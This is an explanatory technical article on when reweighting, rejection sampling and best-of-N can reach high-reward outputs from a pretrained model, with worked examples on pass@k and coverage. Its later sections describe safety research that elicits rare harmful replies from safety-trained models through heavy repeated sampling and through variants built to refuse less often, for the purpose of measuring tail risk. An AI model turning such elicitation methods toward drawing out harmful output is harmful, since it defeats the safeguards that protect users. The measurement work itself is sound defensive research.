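# When reweighting or filtering a pretrained model's samples can reach high-reward outputs, and when it cannot

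## What reweighting and filtering do to a pretrained model's outputs

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces text, images or other data at random, with some outputs much more likely than others. Developers set those probabilities by pretraining the model, which means fitting it to a very large collection of examples. To get better outputs, people can train the model further, which changes its internal parameters, or they can leave the parameters alone, draw many samples, score each one, and keep or favour those with high scores. The second approach needs no training run, and Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* that it works even on a model that outsiders can reach only through a programming interface. However, it can only choose among outputs that the model produces.

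The base model is the pretrained model that supplies the samples; papers also call it the prior or the reference policy. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far, so the probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps to produce an image or other object.

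A reward is a number that rates how good an output is. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the true reward, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct, from the reward model, an imperfect estimate that the person selecting outputs must use instead. We assume the two agree until we discuss reward-model errors. The good set is all outputs whose true reward is high enough to count as success, and $p$ is the total probability the base model gives to that set.

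### The tilted target

Most theory in this area starts from a compromise: raise the average reward, but pay a price for moving away from the base model. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the base model's probability of output $y$ and $r(y)$ for its reward. The aim is then to find the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\text{average of } r(y) \;-\; \beta \times \text{average of } \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

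with both averages taken under $\pi$. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation. Differentiate with respect to each $\pi(y)$, add a constant $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero: $r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

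$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all outputs. This is the tilted target: the base probability times an exponential of the reward, rescaled to sum to one. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same product for diffusion models.

When $\beta$ is large, the exponential is close to one for every output and the target is nearly the base model. As $\beta$ shrinks, probability moves toward the outputs with the highest reward. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, spell out the extreme case, which is plain reward maximisation over the base model's support. The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability, and no tilt can enlarge it, because zero times any exponential is still zero. (Notation varies. Wang and colleagues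 write $e^{\beta r}$, so their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one, and Madhow and colleagues use the letter $\alpha$ for what is $\beta$ above.)

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. Setting $\beta \approx 1.44$ makes each extra point of reward double an answer's weight.

| Output | Base probability | Reward | Weight $e^{r/\beta}$ | Base × weight | Target probability | Density ratio |
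|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 1.25 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The products sum to $Z = 1.6$, and dividing each one by 1.6 gives the target distribution. With $\beta \approx 0.43$, each point of reward would multiply the weight by ten, and C's target probability would be 74%. A fourth answer with a reward of 50 and a base probability of zero would have a target probability of zero at either value of $\beta$.

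The last column uses the density ratio, which is the target's probability of an output divided by the proposal's. The proposal is the distribution the samples come from. It may be the base model or a changed version of it, such as the same model with a different prompt. In the toy case the proposal is the base model, so a ratio of 2.5 for C means that the target produces C two and a half times as often as the base model does.

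### Three procedures, worked by hand

Suppose four draws from the toy base model come out as A, B, A, C.

Importance sampling keeps all four draws and weights each in proportion to its density ratio, so that weighted averages over the draws estimate averages under the target. The weights are 1, 2, 1 and 4, which sum to 8, and the weighted average reward is (0 + 2 + 0 + 8)/8 = 1.25. This is higher than the true average under the target, 0.875, because C appeared once in four draws although its base probability is one in ten. Ten draws with six As, three Bs and one C would have given exactly 0.875.

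Dividing by the sum of the weights makes this the self-normalised version, which doesn't need $Z$. For a language model, computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible token sequence. The ordinary version uses the exact density ratios and divides by the number of draws. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (Owen, 2025) states that the ordinary version requires the proposal to give positive probability to every output that the target can produce and for which the averaged quantity is not zero. It states that the self-normalised version requires positive probability for every output the target can produce, because the denominator must also be estimated correctly.

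Rejection sampling returns an output instead of an average. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, trace the method to John von Neumann in 1951. As they describe it, the method uses a number $M$ at least as large as every density ratio and accepts each draw with probability equal to its ratio divided by $M$. In the toy case $M = 2.5$, so the acceptance probabilities are 0.25 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. The sampler picks a random number between 0 and 1 for each draw and accepts the draw if the number is below its acceptance probability. If the numbers are 0.61, 0.83 and 0.12, the first A fails (0.61 is above 0.25), B fails (0.83 is above 0.5), and the second A passes (0.12 is below 0.25). The procedure then stops and returns A, the worst answer of the three.

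That is correct behaviour, since the target produces A 37.5% of the time. Every accepted draw follows the target exactly, and each draw has a $1/M$ chance of acceptance, so one sample takes 2.5 draws on average. $Z$ cancels here too, because the acceptance probability equals $e^{(r(y) - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. A stronger tilt requires more draws per sample. In the toy case, the average rises toward ten as $\beta$ falls, which is one over C's base probability. Madhow and colleagues note that strong tilts make rejection sampling computationally infeasible for realistic models.

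Llorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, treat both methods as ways of weighting draws. Rejection sampling in effect randomly gives each draw a weight of 0 or 1, whereas importance sampling gives it a fixed fractional weight, which removes a source of noise from any average. The mean of the raw weights also estimates $Z$ without extra sampling. In the example, this mean is 2, and the true value is 1.6.

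Best-of-N is simpler than either. It draws $N$ outputs, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. On the same four draws it returns C. Repeated many times, best-of-4 returns A 13% of the time, B 53% and C 34%. No value of $N$, including 4, reproduces the target in the table. Wang and colleagues make the general point that best-of-N need not approximate the tilted distribution at finite $N$. A variant called soft best-of-N comes closer by picking one of the $N$ draws at random, with probability proportional to its weight. On the four draws above, it would return C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) describes this as importance resampling. The output distribution of soft best-of-N approaches the tilted target as $N$ grows.

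### Finding, sampling and estimating

People use these procedures for different ends, and a budget that is ample for one can be hopeless for another.

Someone who needs a single working program needs only one good output, even if it is atypical. At least one draw must be good, and the scoring must identify it. If C is the only good answer in the toy case, getting it takes ten draws on average.

Sampling faithfully from a target is a different task from finding a high-reward output. It matters when the outputs should keep the base model's variety, or stay close enough to the base model to remain sensible. In the toy case, rejection sampling takes 2.5 draws per sample on average, fewer than finding C takes, because most samples from the target are A or B. The two tasks coincide when the target is the base model restricted to the good set, since the first draw that lands in the set is then an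 exact sample from the target.

Estimating a probability or an average usually requires the most samples. To measure C's base probability of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.01, plain sampling needs 900 draws. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied how often randomly generated inputs make small language models output a given token, using tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls, and plain sampling with that many calls almost always gives an estimate of zero. Finding the true values took about 4.3 billion samples. The paper's importance samplers beat plain sampling by drawing inputs from a distribution that made the rare token more frequent, then reweighting the results to correct for the change. The improvement came from changing the distribution,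 since reweighting draws that contain no instance of an event still gives an estimate of zero.

### Zero probability and small probability

If all high-reward outputs lie outside the pretrained model's support, neither drawing more samples nor reweighting them can produce one. If these outputs are within the support but have very little total probability, enough samples will eventually include one, though this may take impractically many. The two cases need different remedies but can look identical in the data.

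Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Invisible Leash?* that the softmax function, which turns a model's internal scores into token probabilities, gives every token a positive probability. Every finite output that the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability too. Many correct answers are nonetheless, in their phrase, "effectively invisible" under finite sampling. If each draw succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent draws is $1-(1-s)^n$. They sampled at most 16,384 responses per question. With that many draws, a question with $s$ equal to one in a million would yield no successes about 98% of the time, which is the same result that a question with $s = 0$ would give.

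True zeros mostly come from the generation rules. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the common ones, which discard unlikely tokens before each draw:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold (a different $p$ from the good set's).
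- Min-p sampling keeps tokens at least a chosen fraction as probable as the most probable one.
- Epsilon sampling keeps tokens above a fixed probability floor.

If a sampler discards a token at some position, it can't produce any output that needs that token there, because the output's probability is a product of token probabilities and one of them is zero. If A, B and C were single tokens, top-k sampling with k = 2 would give A a probability of 0.67, B 0.33 and C 0.

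Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often such rules exclude the words that people write. They ran five open models over human-written fiction, encyclopedia articles and news. Top-k sampling excluded about 18% of the writers' tokens at k = 10 and about 8% at k = 50. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 also excluded about 8%. In a separate test on GPT-2 models, top-k sampling at k = 10 excluded 42% of the tokens in content words and 12% of those in function words such as "the" and "of".

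These exclusion rates compound over a long text. If each token independently had an 8% chance of being excluded, only about one 100-token human passage in 4,000 would remain intact. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions can depend on one another, so this figure is only a rough guide. A human passage is also only one of many acceptable answers, so excluding it doesn't necessarily exclude the others. Truncation can even raise $p$, because it redistributes the excluded tokens' probability among the remaining tokens.

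Temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities, leaves the support unchanged at any positive value. At zero, the model always takes the top token, so a given prompt has only one possible output. Software defaults can apply truncation the user didn't request, so it is worth checking the settings before attributing a failure to the model. Length limits also make some outputs impossible. If generation stops after 1,000 tokens, a proof that needs 1,200 has probability zero, however well the model could have written it.

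### One good output in a million

Suppose a base model is given a hard programming prompt, and a program counts as good if it passes every test. Let the total base probability of good programs be $p = 0.000001$. This total could come from ten thousand correct programs, each with a probability of one in ten billion. The chance of sampling a good program depends only on the total, however it is divided among the programs. The good programs are in the base model's support, so their total probability is small but not zero.

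If good programs have a reward of 1 and all others 0, a tilt with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the good programs' weight by 2.7, and fewer than three in a million samples from the target are good. For half the samples to be good, $e^{1/\beta}$ has to be about a million, which means $\beta \approx 0.072$. The density ratio of a good program is then 500,000, so rejection sampling accepts one draw in 500,000, and half of the accepted draws are bad. Each good program therefore takes a million draws on average, the same as without the tilt.

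Two standard measures express how far a target distribution is from a proposal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under the target, of the logarithm of the density ratio, and is what $\beta$ multiplies in the compromise above. The chi-squared divergence is the average, under the proposal, of the squared density ratio, minus one. Some papers halve it, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. Both divergences are zero when the two distributions are the same. In the A, B, C example, the KL divergence is 0.14 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.33. For a target that produces only the good programs, the density ratio is a million on the good set and zero elsewhere, which gives a KL divergence of 13.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 999,999. The KL divergence stays small because it uses the logarithm of the ratio, while squaring lets a few very large ratios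 dominate the chi-squared divergence. Huang and colleagues measure coverage, meaning how well the base model's probability extends over the outputs of a better policy, by the average density ratio under the target. This equals the chi-squared divergence plus one, so here it is a million. If the target gives any probability to outputs outside the proposal's support, both divergences are infinite.

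## Estimating how likely a good output is and how many draws it takes

Suppose the checker is perfect, so that it accepts every good output and rejects every bad one. Best-of-N then fails only when all $N$ draws are bad. A single draw is bad with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent draws are all bad with probability $(1-p)^N$, which leaves

$$P(\text{at least one good output}) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

This can't exceed $Np$, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. While $Np$ is well below one, the two are nearly equal. For the programming prompt, where $p$ is one in a million, they compare as follows:

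| Draws $N$ | Ceiling $Np$ | Chance of at least one good program |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63.2% |
| 3,000,000 | above 100%, so no limit | 95.0% |

The chance that all $N$ draws fail is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure chance $\delta$ gives $N \approx \ln(1/\delta)/p$ for small $p$. A 95% chance of at least one good output therefore takes about $3/p$ draws, or roughly 3 million when $p = 10^{-6}$, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6 million.

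If each program is 500 tokens long, 3 million draws come to 1.5 billion tokens. That is far too many for a routine request but might be reasonable for one valuable problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) notes that the competitive-programming system AlphaCode was still improving at a million samples per problem. If $p$ were one in a billion, the same 95% chance would take 3 billion draws.

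The formula assumes independent draws. Fresh samples from the same prompt with the same settings are independent, but draws that share some random choice are not. Suppose a user randomly rewords the prompt once and uses that wording for every draw, and that half the possible wordings have a success rate of two in a million while the other half have zero. A single draw still succeeds one time in a million on average, but the chance of at least one success in 3 million draws is just under 50% instead of 95%, because half the time the chosen wording cannot succeed. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) states the general result that correlated attempts of this kind succeed less often than $1-(1-s)^n$, where $s$ is the success rate of one attempt and $n$ the number of attempts. The upper bound $Np$ still holds, because adding up probabilities doesn't require independence.

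### Estimating p for one prompt

In practice, nobody knows $p$ in advance. It can be estimated as $c/N$, where $c$ is the number of good outputs among $N$ draws. For small $p$, the relative standard error of this estimate is about $1/\sqrt{c}$, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 good outputs. If $p$ is one in a million, that means about 100 million draws, over thirty times as many as are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one good output.

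People often want pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, and not $p$ itself. Putting $c/N$ into the formula in place of $p$ gives an answer that is too low on average, because $1-(1-p)^k$ curves downward as a function of $p$. The standard estimator, which Brown and colleagues credit to Mark Chen and colleagues (2021), avoids this bias:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad k \le N.$$

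The fraction is the share of $k$-sized subsets of the draws that contain no correct answer. Each $k$-sized subset is a sample of $k$ independent draws, so averaging over all of them gives an unbiased estimate. With 10 draws, 2 of them correct, and $k = 5$, 56 of the 252 subsets contain no correct answer. The estimate is $1 - 56/252 = 0.78$, whereas plugging in $c/N = 0.2$ gives 0.67.

An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. After 1,000 draws on the programming prompt, the estimate of pass@1 is zero 99.9% of the time. Otherwise there is usually one success, and the estimate is one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too high. These errors average out over many repetitions, but no single run of 1,000 draws can come close to the true value. The estimator also works only for $k \le N$, so a thousand draws can't give pass@1,000,000 without some further assumption about $p$.

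A run of $N$ draws with no successes still gives an upper bound on $p$. The probability of such a run is $(1-p)^N$, which equals 0.05 when $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$, or about $3/N$. Any larger $p$ would produce $N$ straight failures less than 5% of the time, so this value is a 95% upper confidence bound. The bound is 26% after ten failures (the approximation gives 30%) and about 0.003 after a thousand, which is still three thousand times the true value of $p$ for the programming prompt. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million failures, and no finite number of failures lowers it to zero.

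If we already have a good answer, its probability gives a lower bound on $p$ without any sampling, because the good set contains that answer. One pass through the model computes this probability, and the calculation should use the same temperature and truncation rules as the sampler. Adding the probabilities of other good answers, each counted once, raises the bound.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the one-in-a-million total comes from ten thousand correct programs, each with a probability of one in ten billion. Scoring one of them gives a figure ten thousand times too low, and a user who mistook that figure for $p$ would plan for 30 billion draws when 3 million would do. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out that an earlier forecasting method by Jones and colleagues (2025) used the probability of one fixed, hand-written output in place of the probability of a whole class of outputs.

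### What an average over prompts hides

Benchmarks usually report an average over many prompts, which is a poor guide to how many draws any one prompt needs. For example, if one prompt has $p = 0.5$ and another has $p = 10^{-6}$, their average success rate on a single draw is about 25%, as it is for two prompts that both have $p = 0.25$.

| Draws per prompt | Prompt with $p = 0.5$ | Prompt with $p = 0.000001$ | Average of the two | Average if both had $p = 0.25$ |
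|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.0001% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.001% | 50.0% | 94.4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1.0% | 50.5% | 100% |
| 3,000,000 | 100% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

The averages are equal at one draw and differ after that. Between ten draws and ten thousand, the unequal pair's average rises by half a percentage point, because the easy prompt already succeeds almost always and the hard one still rarely does. Reporting each prompt's success rate separately would have made this clear immediately.

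Brown and colleagues made the best-known early measurements of repeated sampling, using models that are now old. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming, and up to 250 on real software bugs. For each number of samples, they measured the share of problems solved by at least one sample. They call this share "coverage", which is different from the density-ratio coverage used here. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive-programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a very small model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics. On the software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

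For the two sets of mathematics word problems, a sample passed if its final answer was right, so the pass rates could include lucky guesses and faulty arguments. The checker could also reject correct answers. For example, the larger Llama model fell short of 100% on the school problems because one answer was mislabelled.

In one exception to the study's other results, no Pythia model solved any of the competitive-programming problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. By the $3/N$ rule, the upper bound on each problem's $p$ is about 0.0003. Pooling the draws from all the problems would give a much tighter bound, but only on the average $p$, and one problem could still have a $p$ far above that average.

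The study also compared models using the same total computation. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved more problems than the 70-billion-parameter version on three of the four tasks tested, but the larger model was almost always better for competitive programming. The expected computation needed for a first success is the computation per draw divided by $p$, so a model with a lower $p$ can still need less computation overall if each draw takes little enough.

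Brown and colleagues found that, in the averaged curves, the logarithm of the share solved was often roughly $ak^b$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to each model and task. This looked odd because the failure rate on any single problem is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power of $k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They plotted each problem separately, using the earlier Pythia data on 128 mathematics problems and data from attempts to get other models to comply with 159 harmful requests. Each problem's failure rate fell exponentially, as expected. The power law appeared only after averaging over problems, and it came from those with very small $p$.

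A simple case shows how. Suppose $p$ varies evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark. The average failure rate after $k$ draws is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Ninety-nine draws leave 1% of the problems unsolved, and getting to 0.1% takes 999. The easy problems are solved early, so those still unsolved after $k$ draws mostly have $p$ below about $1/k$. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. If the density of problems near $p = 0$ behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$, the average failure rate behaves like $C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$ for large $k$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies a density of this form near zero. One model in their data, Llama 3 8B Instruct, did not have such a density. Every request had at least one successful attempt within the sampling budget, and the model's average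 improved faster than any power law.

The number of draws to budget for depends heavily on how fast the failure rate falls with more draws. If the failure rate after $k$ draws is $k^{-b}$, *When More Sampling Hurts* works out that halving it multiplies the number of draws needed by $2^{1/b}$. That means twice as many draws when $b = 1$ and about ten times as many when $b = 0.3$.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used their result to forecast pass@k for larger $k$. Sampling can't measure a success rate between zero and $1/N$, but it does show how many problems had no successes. They fit a smooth distribution of $p$ across problems so that the share between zero and $1/N$ matches the share with no successes, then compute pass@k from the fitted curve. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the relative error was about a tenth of that from the usual method of fitting a line to the averages. The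 method's weakness is the shape it assumes for the distribution below $1/N$. Problems with $p = 0$ are also counted there, and a smooth curve spreads them over small positive values, so it predicts steady improvement on problems that more sampling will never solve. *When More Sampling Hurts* treats these problems separately, as a fixed share that no amount of sampling can reduce.

More recent measurements confirm how much a single draw can miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests and drew 10,000 replies to each. The event they counted was a harmful reply, which is the opposite of a good output, but the arithmetic is the same. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, and at least one of 10,000 draws was harmful for 74%. For Olmo-3-7B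 the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Even the ranking of models depended on the budget: Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at small numbers of draws and less safe beyond about 1,000. (Researchers have also used pass@k at large $k$ to compare base models with their further-trained versions.)

### The coverage profile

Pass@k depends on one particular reward. A more general question is how well a base model covers everything that some better policy would produce. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, answer it with a quantity they call the coverage profile. For a comparison policy $\pi$, a base model $\pi_0$, prompts $x$ and outputs $y$, it is

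$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = P_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

The profile at $N$ is the probability that an output drawn from the better policy has a density ratio of $N$ or more. Such an output is too rare under the base model for about $N$ draws to find it reliably. Despite the name, smaller values are better.

In the example with answers A, B and C, the density ratios were 0.625, 1.25 and 2.5. Only C has a ratio above 2, and the target produces C a quarter of the time, so $\text{Cov}_2 = 0.25$ and $\text{Cov}_3 = 0$. If the target for the programming prompt produces only good programs, every ratio equals one million, so the profile is 1 for every $N$ up to a million and 0 above it.

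The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, while the coverage profile describes the ratio's whole distribution. A single rare answer can make the average badly misleading. Suppose an answer with a true probability of 0.001 is missing from a small training set, so the fitted model gives it probability zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001 at every large $N$, because the answers that make up the rest of the true probability are still easy to draw from the model.

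Chen and colleagues prove that the profile satisfies $\text{Cov}_N \le \text{KL}/(\ln N - 1 + 1/N)$, but this bound can be extremely loose. On the programming prompt, where the KL divergence is 13.8, it guarantees a profile below 0.1 only once $N$ passes $10^{60}$, while the actual profile drops to zero just above $N = 10^6$. The bound is nearly exact for other pairs of distributions, so no better general bound based on KL alone is available.

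The paper's main claim about sampling is that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. Two propositions of different strength support it. The sufficiency result assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a level $M$ at which $\text{Cov}_M$ is at most one half. If $N \ge 2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, the average reward of best-of-N is at most $\text{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ below that of the comparison policy. On the programming prompt, with $M$ just above a million and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 6 million draws, about twice the exact number, which is tight for a general theorem.

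For necessity, they prove that for any comparison policy and any $N$ of at least 2, there is some reward for which best-of-N falls short of that policy by at least half of $\text{Cov}_{2N}$. They set the reward to 1 on exactly the outputs whose density ratio is at least $2N$. The base model gives this set at most $1/(2N)$ of the probability that the comparison policy gives it, so by the ceiling $Np$, $N$ draws hit the set at most half as often as one draw from the comparison policy.

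Poor coverage of a comparison policy rules out a guarantee that holds for every reward, but best-of-N can still succeed on a given task. For example, a comparison policy might write every program in an unusual style that the base model almost never uses. The coverage profile is then very poor, but best-of-N still works well if the reward only checks correctness and the base model often writes correct programs in an ordinary style.

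Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the KL divergence improved while coverage got worse. They trained small transformers to find paths through layered graphs. Each graph had four valid paths, but the training data showed only one of them, chosen by a hidden rule. Wherever the path could branch, the rule in 90% of the graphs picked the node whose number matched the layer's number in being odd or even, and in the other 10% it picked the node that didn't match. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but this required a calculation over half the graph's nodes that was too hard for the model to learn.

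The model was first trained on a broader mixture of graphs and then on this 90/10 mixture. During the second stage, the KL divergence from the data fell throughout, but the coverage profile improved only until about the middle and then deteriorated, as the model fit the common class more closely and the rarer class less well. Across checkpoints, KL and the coverage profile predicted pass@N about equally well at small $N$, but the coverage profile predicted it better at large $N$.

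A simplified calculation reproduces the effect. Take a model that can't tell the classes apart and splits its probability between the two candidate paths.

| Share given to the common rule's path | KL divergence | $\text{Cov}_5$ | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.1 | 82% | 94.1% |

Moving from an even split to 90/10 halves the KL divergence and greatly improves the first draw. It also makes the rarer path ten times less likely under the model than in the data, and lowers pass@5. Choosing a model by its average prediction error alone can therefore be a mistake when many samples will be drawn.

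Chen and colleagues warn that the coverage profile of a real model cannot, in general, be computed. The formula uses $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability of each output under the data or the better policy, and real data comes as examples without probabilities attached. The KL divergence has the same problem. In the graph experiment, they knew the probabilities because they had written the rule themselves. They name one practical exception, a model trained to imitate a teacher model whose probabilities are available. For other cases, they propose indirect methods that compare candidate models with one another.

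With a perfect checker, we can also avoid the problem by using the base model restricted to the good set as the comparison policy. Every density ratio on a prompt then equals $1/p$ for that prompt, so $\text{Cov}_N$ is the share of prompts whose $p$ is at most $1/N$. For the two prompts in the earlier table, $\text{Cov}_{10}$ is one half, so we can see that one prompt is hard, which we could not see from the average. Sampling can estimate this share, but the draws needed per prompt grow with $N$. A prompt with $p$ exactly $1/N$ produces no success in $N$ draws about 37% of the time.

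### Estimators for rare outputs

Safety researchers have done most of the recent work on measuring small output probabilities, because a failure that occurs once in a million replies will occur daily in a widely used product. Their methods apply to any event a checker can detect.

Importance sampling extends the idea of scoring known answers. The proposal $q$ supplies the outputs, and the estimate is

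$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_0(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ is in the event}],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the event occurred and 0 otherwise. Suppose a proposal wrote good programs half the time and kept their relative probabilities the same as in the base model. Each good draw would then have a weight of two in a million, and 100 draws would estimate $p$ to within about 10%. Plain sampling needs 100 million draws for that.

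Real proposals cover the good programs less evenly. If one favoured only a thousand of the ten thousand good programs, a typical run would return an estimate near one in ten million. The formula is still correct on average, because very occasionally a run would draw one of the other nine thousand and give it an enormous weight. Most runs would draw none of them, and nothing in the results would show that they were missing.

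Angell and colleagues build their proposal from a modified copy of the model in which the event is more common. To limit the size of the weights, they mix its token probabilities with those of the original model, and they can switch back to the original after the first few tokens. With equal mixing, the ratio of original to proposal probability can't exceed 2 for any token, but the ratios for twenty tokens can still multiply to about a million. After the switch, every token has a ratio of exactly 1. They choose the strength of the modification, the mixing share and the switching point by trying many combinations on a tenth of the prompts and keeping the one closest, in estimated KL divergence, to the ideal proposal, which is the original model restricted to the event.

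The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain draws per prompt while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and Angell and colleagues report estimating probabilities around one in ten thousand with 500 samples. The comparison cannot check probabilities much below about that level, and even there the plain-sampling estimate is rough, because 10,000 draws contain one event on average. The comparison also left out prompts on which plain sampling found nothing, where a rare-event method matters most. Some reported estimates are as low as five in a trillion, with nothing to check them against, and one is exactly zero. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and mistakes by the automated judge that decides whether the event occurred carry over into the estimates.

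Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolate instead of reweighting. They blend a 4-billion-parameter model with a variant that refuses harmful requests less often, measure the compliance rate at blends where compliance is common, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate. They then extend the line to estimate the unmodified model's compliance rate. Using prompts with no compliant responses in 100 draws, they tested how well the estimates separated prompts with at least one compliant response in 100,000 draws from prompts with none. The method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer draws and beat importance sampling.

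This test measures only ranking, so the estimated probabilities could all be off by a constant factor without affecting the score. The importance sampler in the comparison drew directly from the modified variant, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues added, so it was a weaker baseline than the published method. The straight line was observed in one model and may not continue into the range where nobody can check it.

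Multilevel splitting takes a different approach and breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For events that contain one another, the probability of the last is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$p = P(E_1)\,P(E_2 \mid E_1)\cdots P(E_m \mid E_{m-1}).$$

A one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten probability given the one before. One way to estimate the event's probability starts with a population of random draws and a score for how close each draw is to the event. The method keeps the top-scoring tenth, sets a threshold at their lowest score, and copies them to refill the population. It then randomly changes the copies so that they still follow the original distribution, restricted to scores above the threshold, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. With 1,000 draws at each of six levels, the relative error would be about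 23% if the changed copies were fully independent. Plain sampling with the same 6,000 draws would have a 99.4% chance of missing the event entirely.

For this to work, the score has to rise gradually. The number of tests passed might serve as the score for programs, provided that some programs pass a few tests, some pass more, and small changes can turn the former into the latter. If every program passes either all the tests or none, there are no intermediate scores to use.

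Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem of estimating how often random inputs make a small model rank a given token first. Text is hard to change in small steps, so they worked with the vector the model computes just before it chooses a token. Their score was how far the target token was ahead of or behind the highest-ranked other token.

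Importance sampling over inputs fails mainly when it finds no input that triggers the event. In Wu and Hilton's comparison, this often happened for the rarest tokens, and the estimate was then exactly zero. Such a zero is weaker evidence than a zero from plain sampling, because the $3/N$ bound now applies to the event's probability under the proposal. Bounding $p$ requires multiplying that bound by the largest possible importance weight on the event, which may be extremely large.

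Wu and Hilton also proposed a method that never returned zero. It divides each internal vector into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. Parulekar and Liu found that this method overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the score penalised over- and underestimates about equally, splitting did better on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one, but when it penalised underestimates much more, Wu and Hilton's method did better.

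Splitting relied on a fitted approximation to the distribution of internal vectors, and some serious underestimates came from a poor fit in the tails. Some of the vectors it visited may not correspond to any possible text. The reference values were also uncertain. For an event with probability one in a billion, 4.3 billion plain samples contain about four occurrences on average, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. All of this evidence comes from models with one to four layers.

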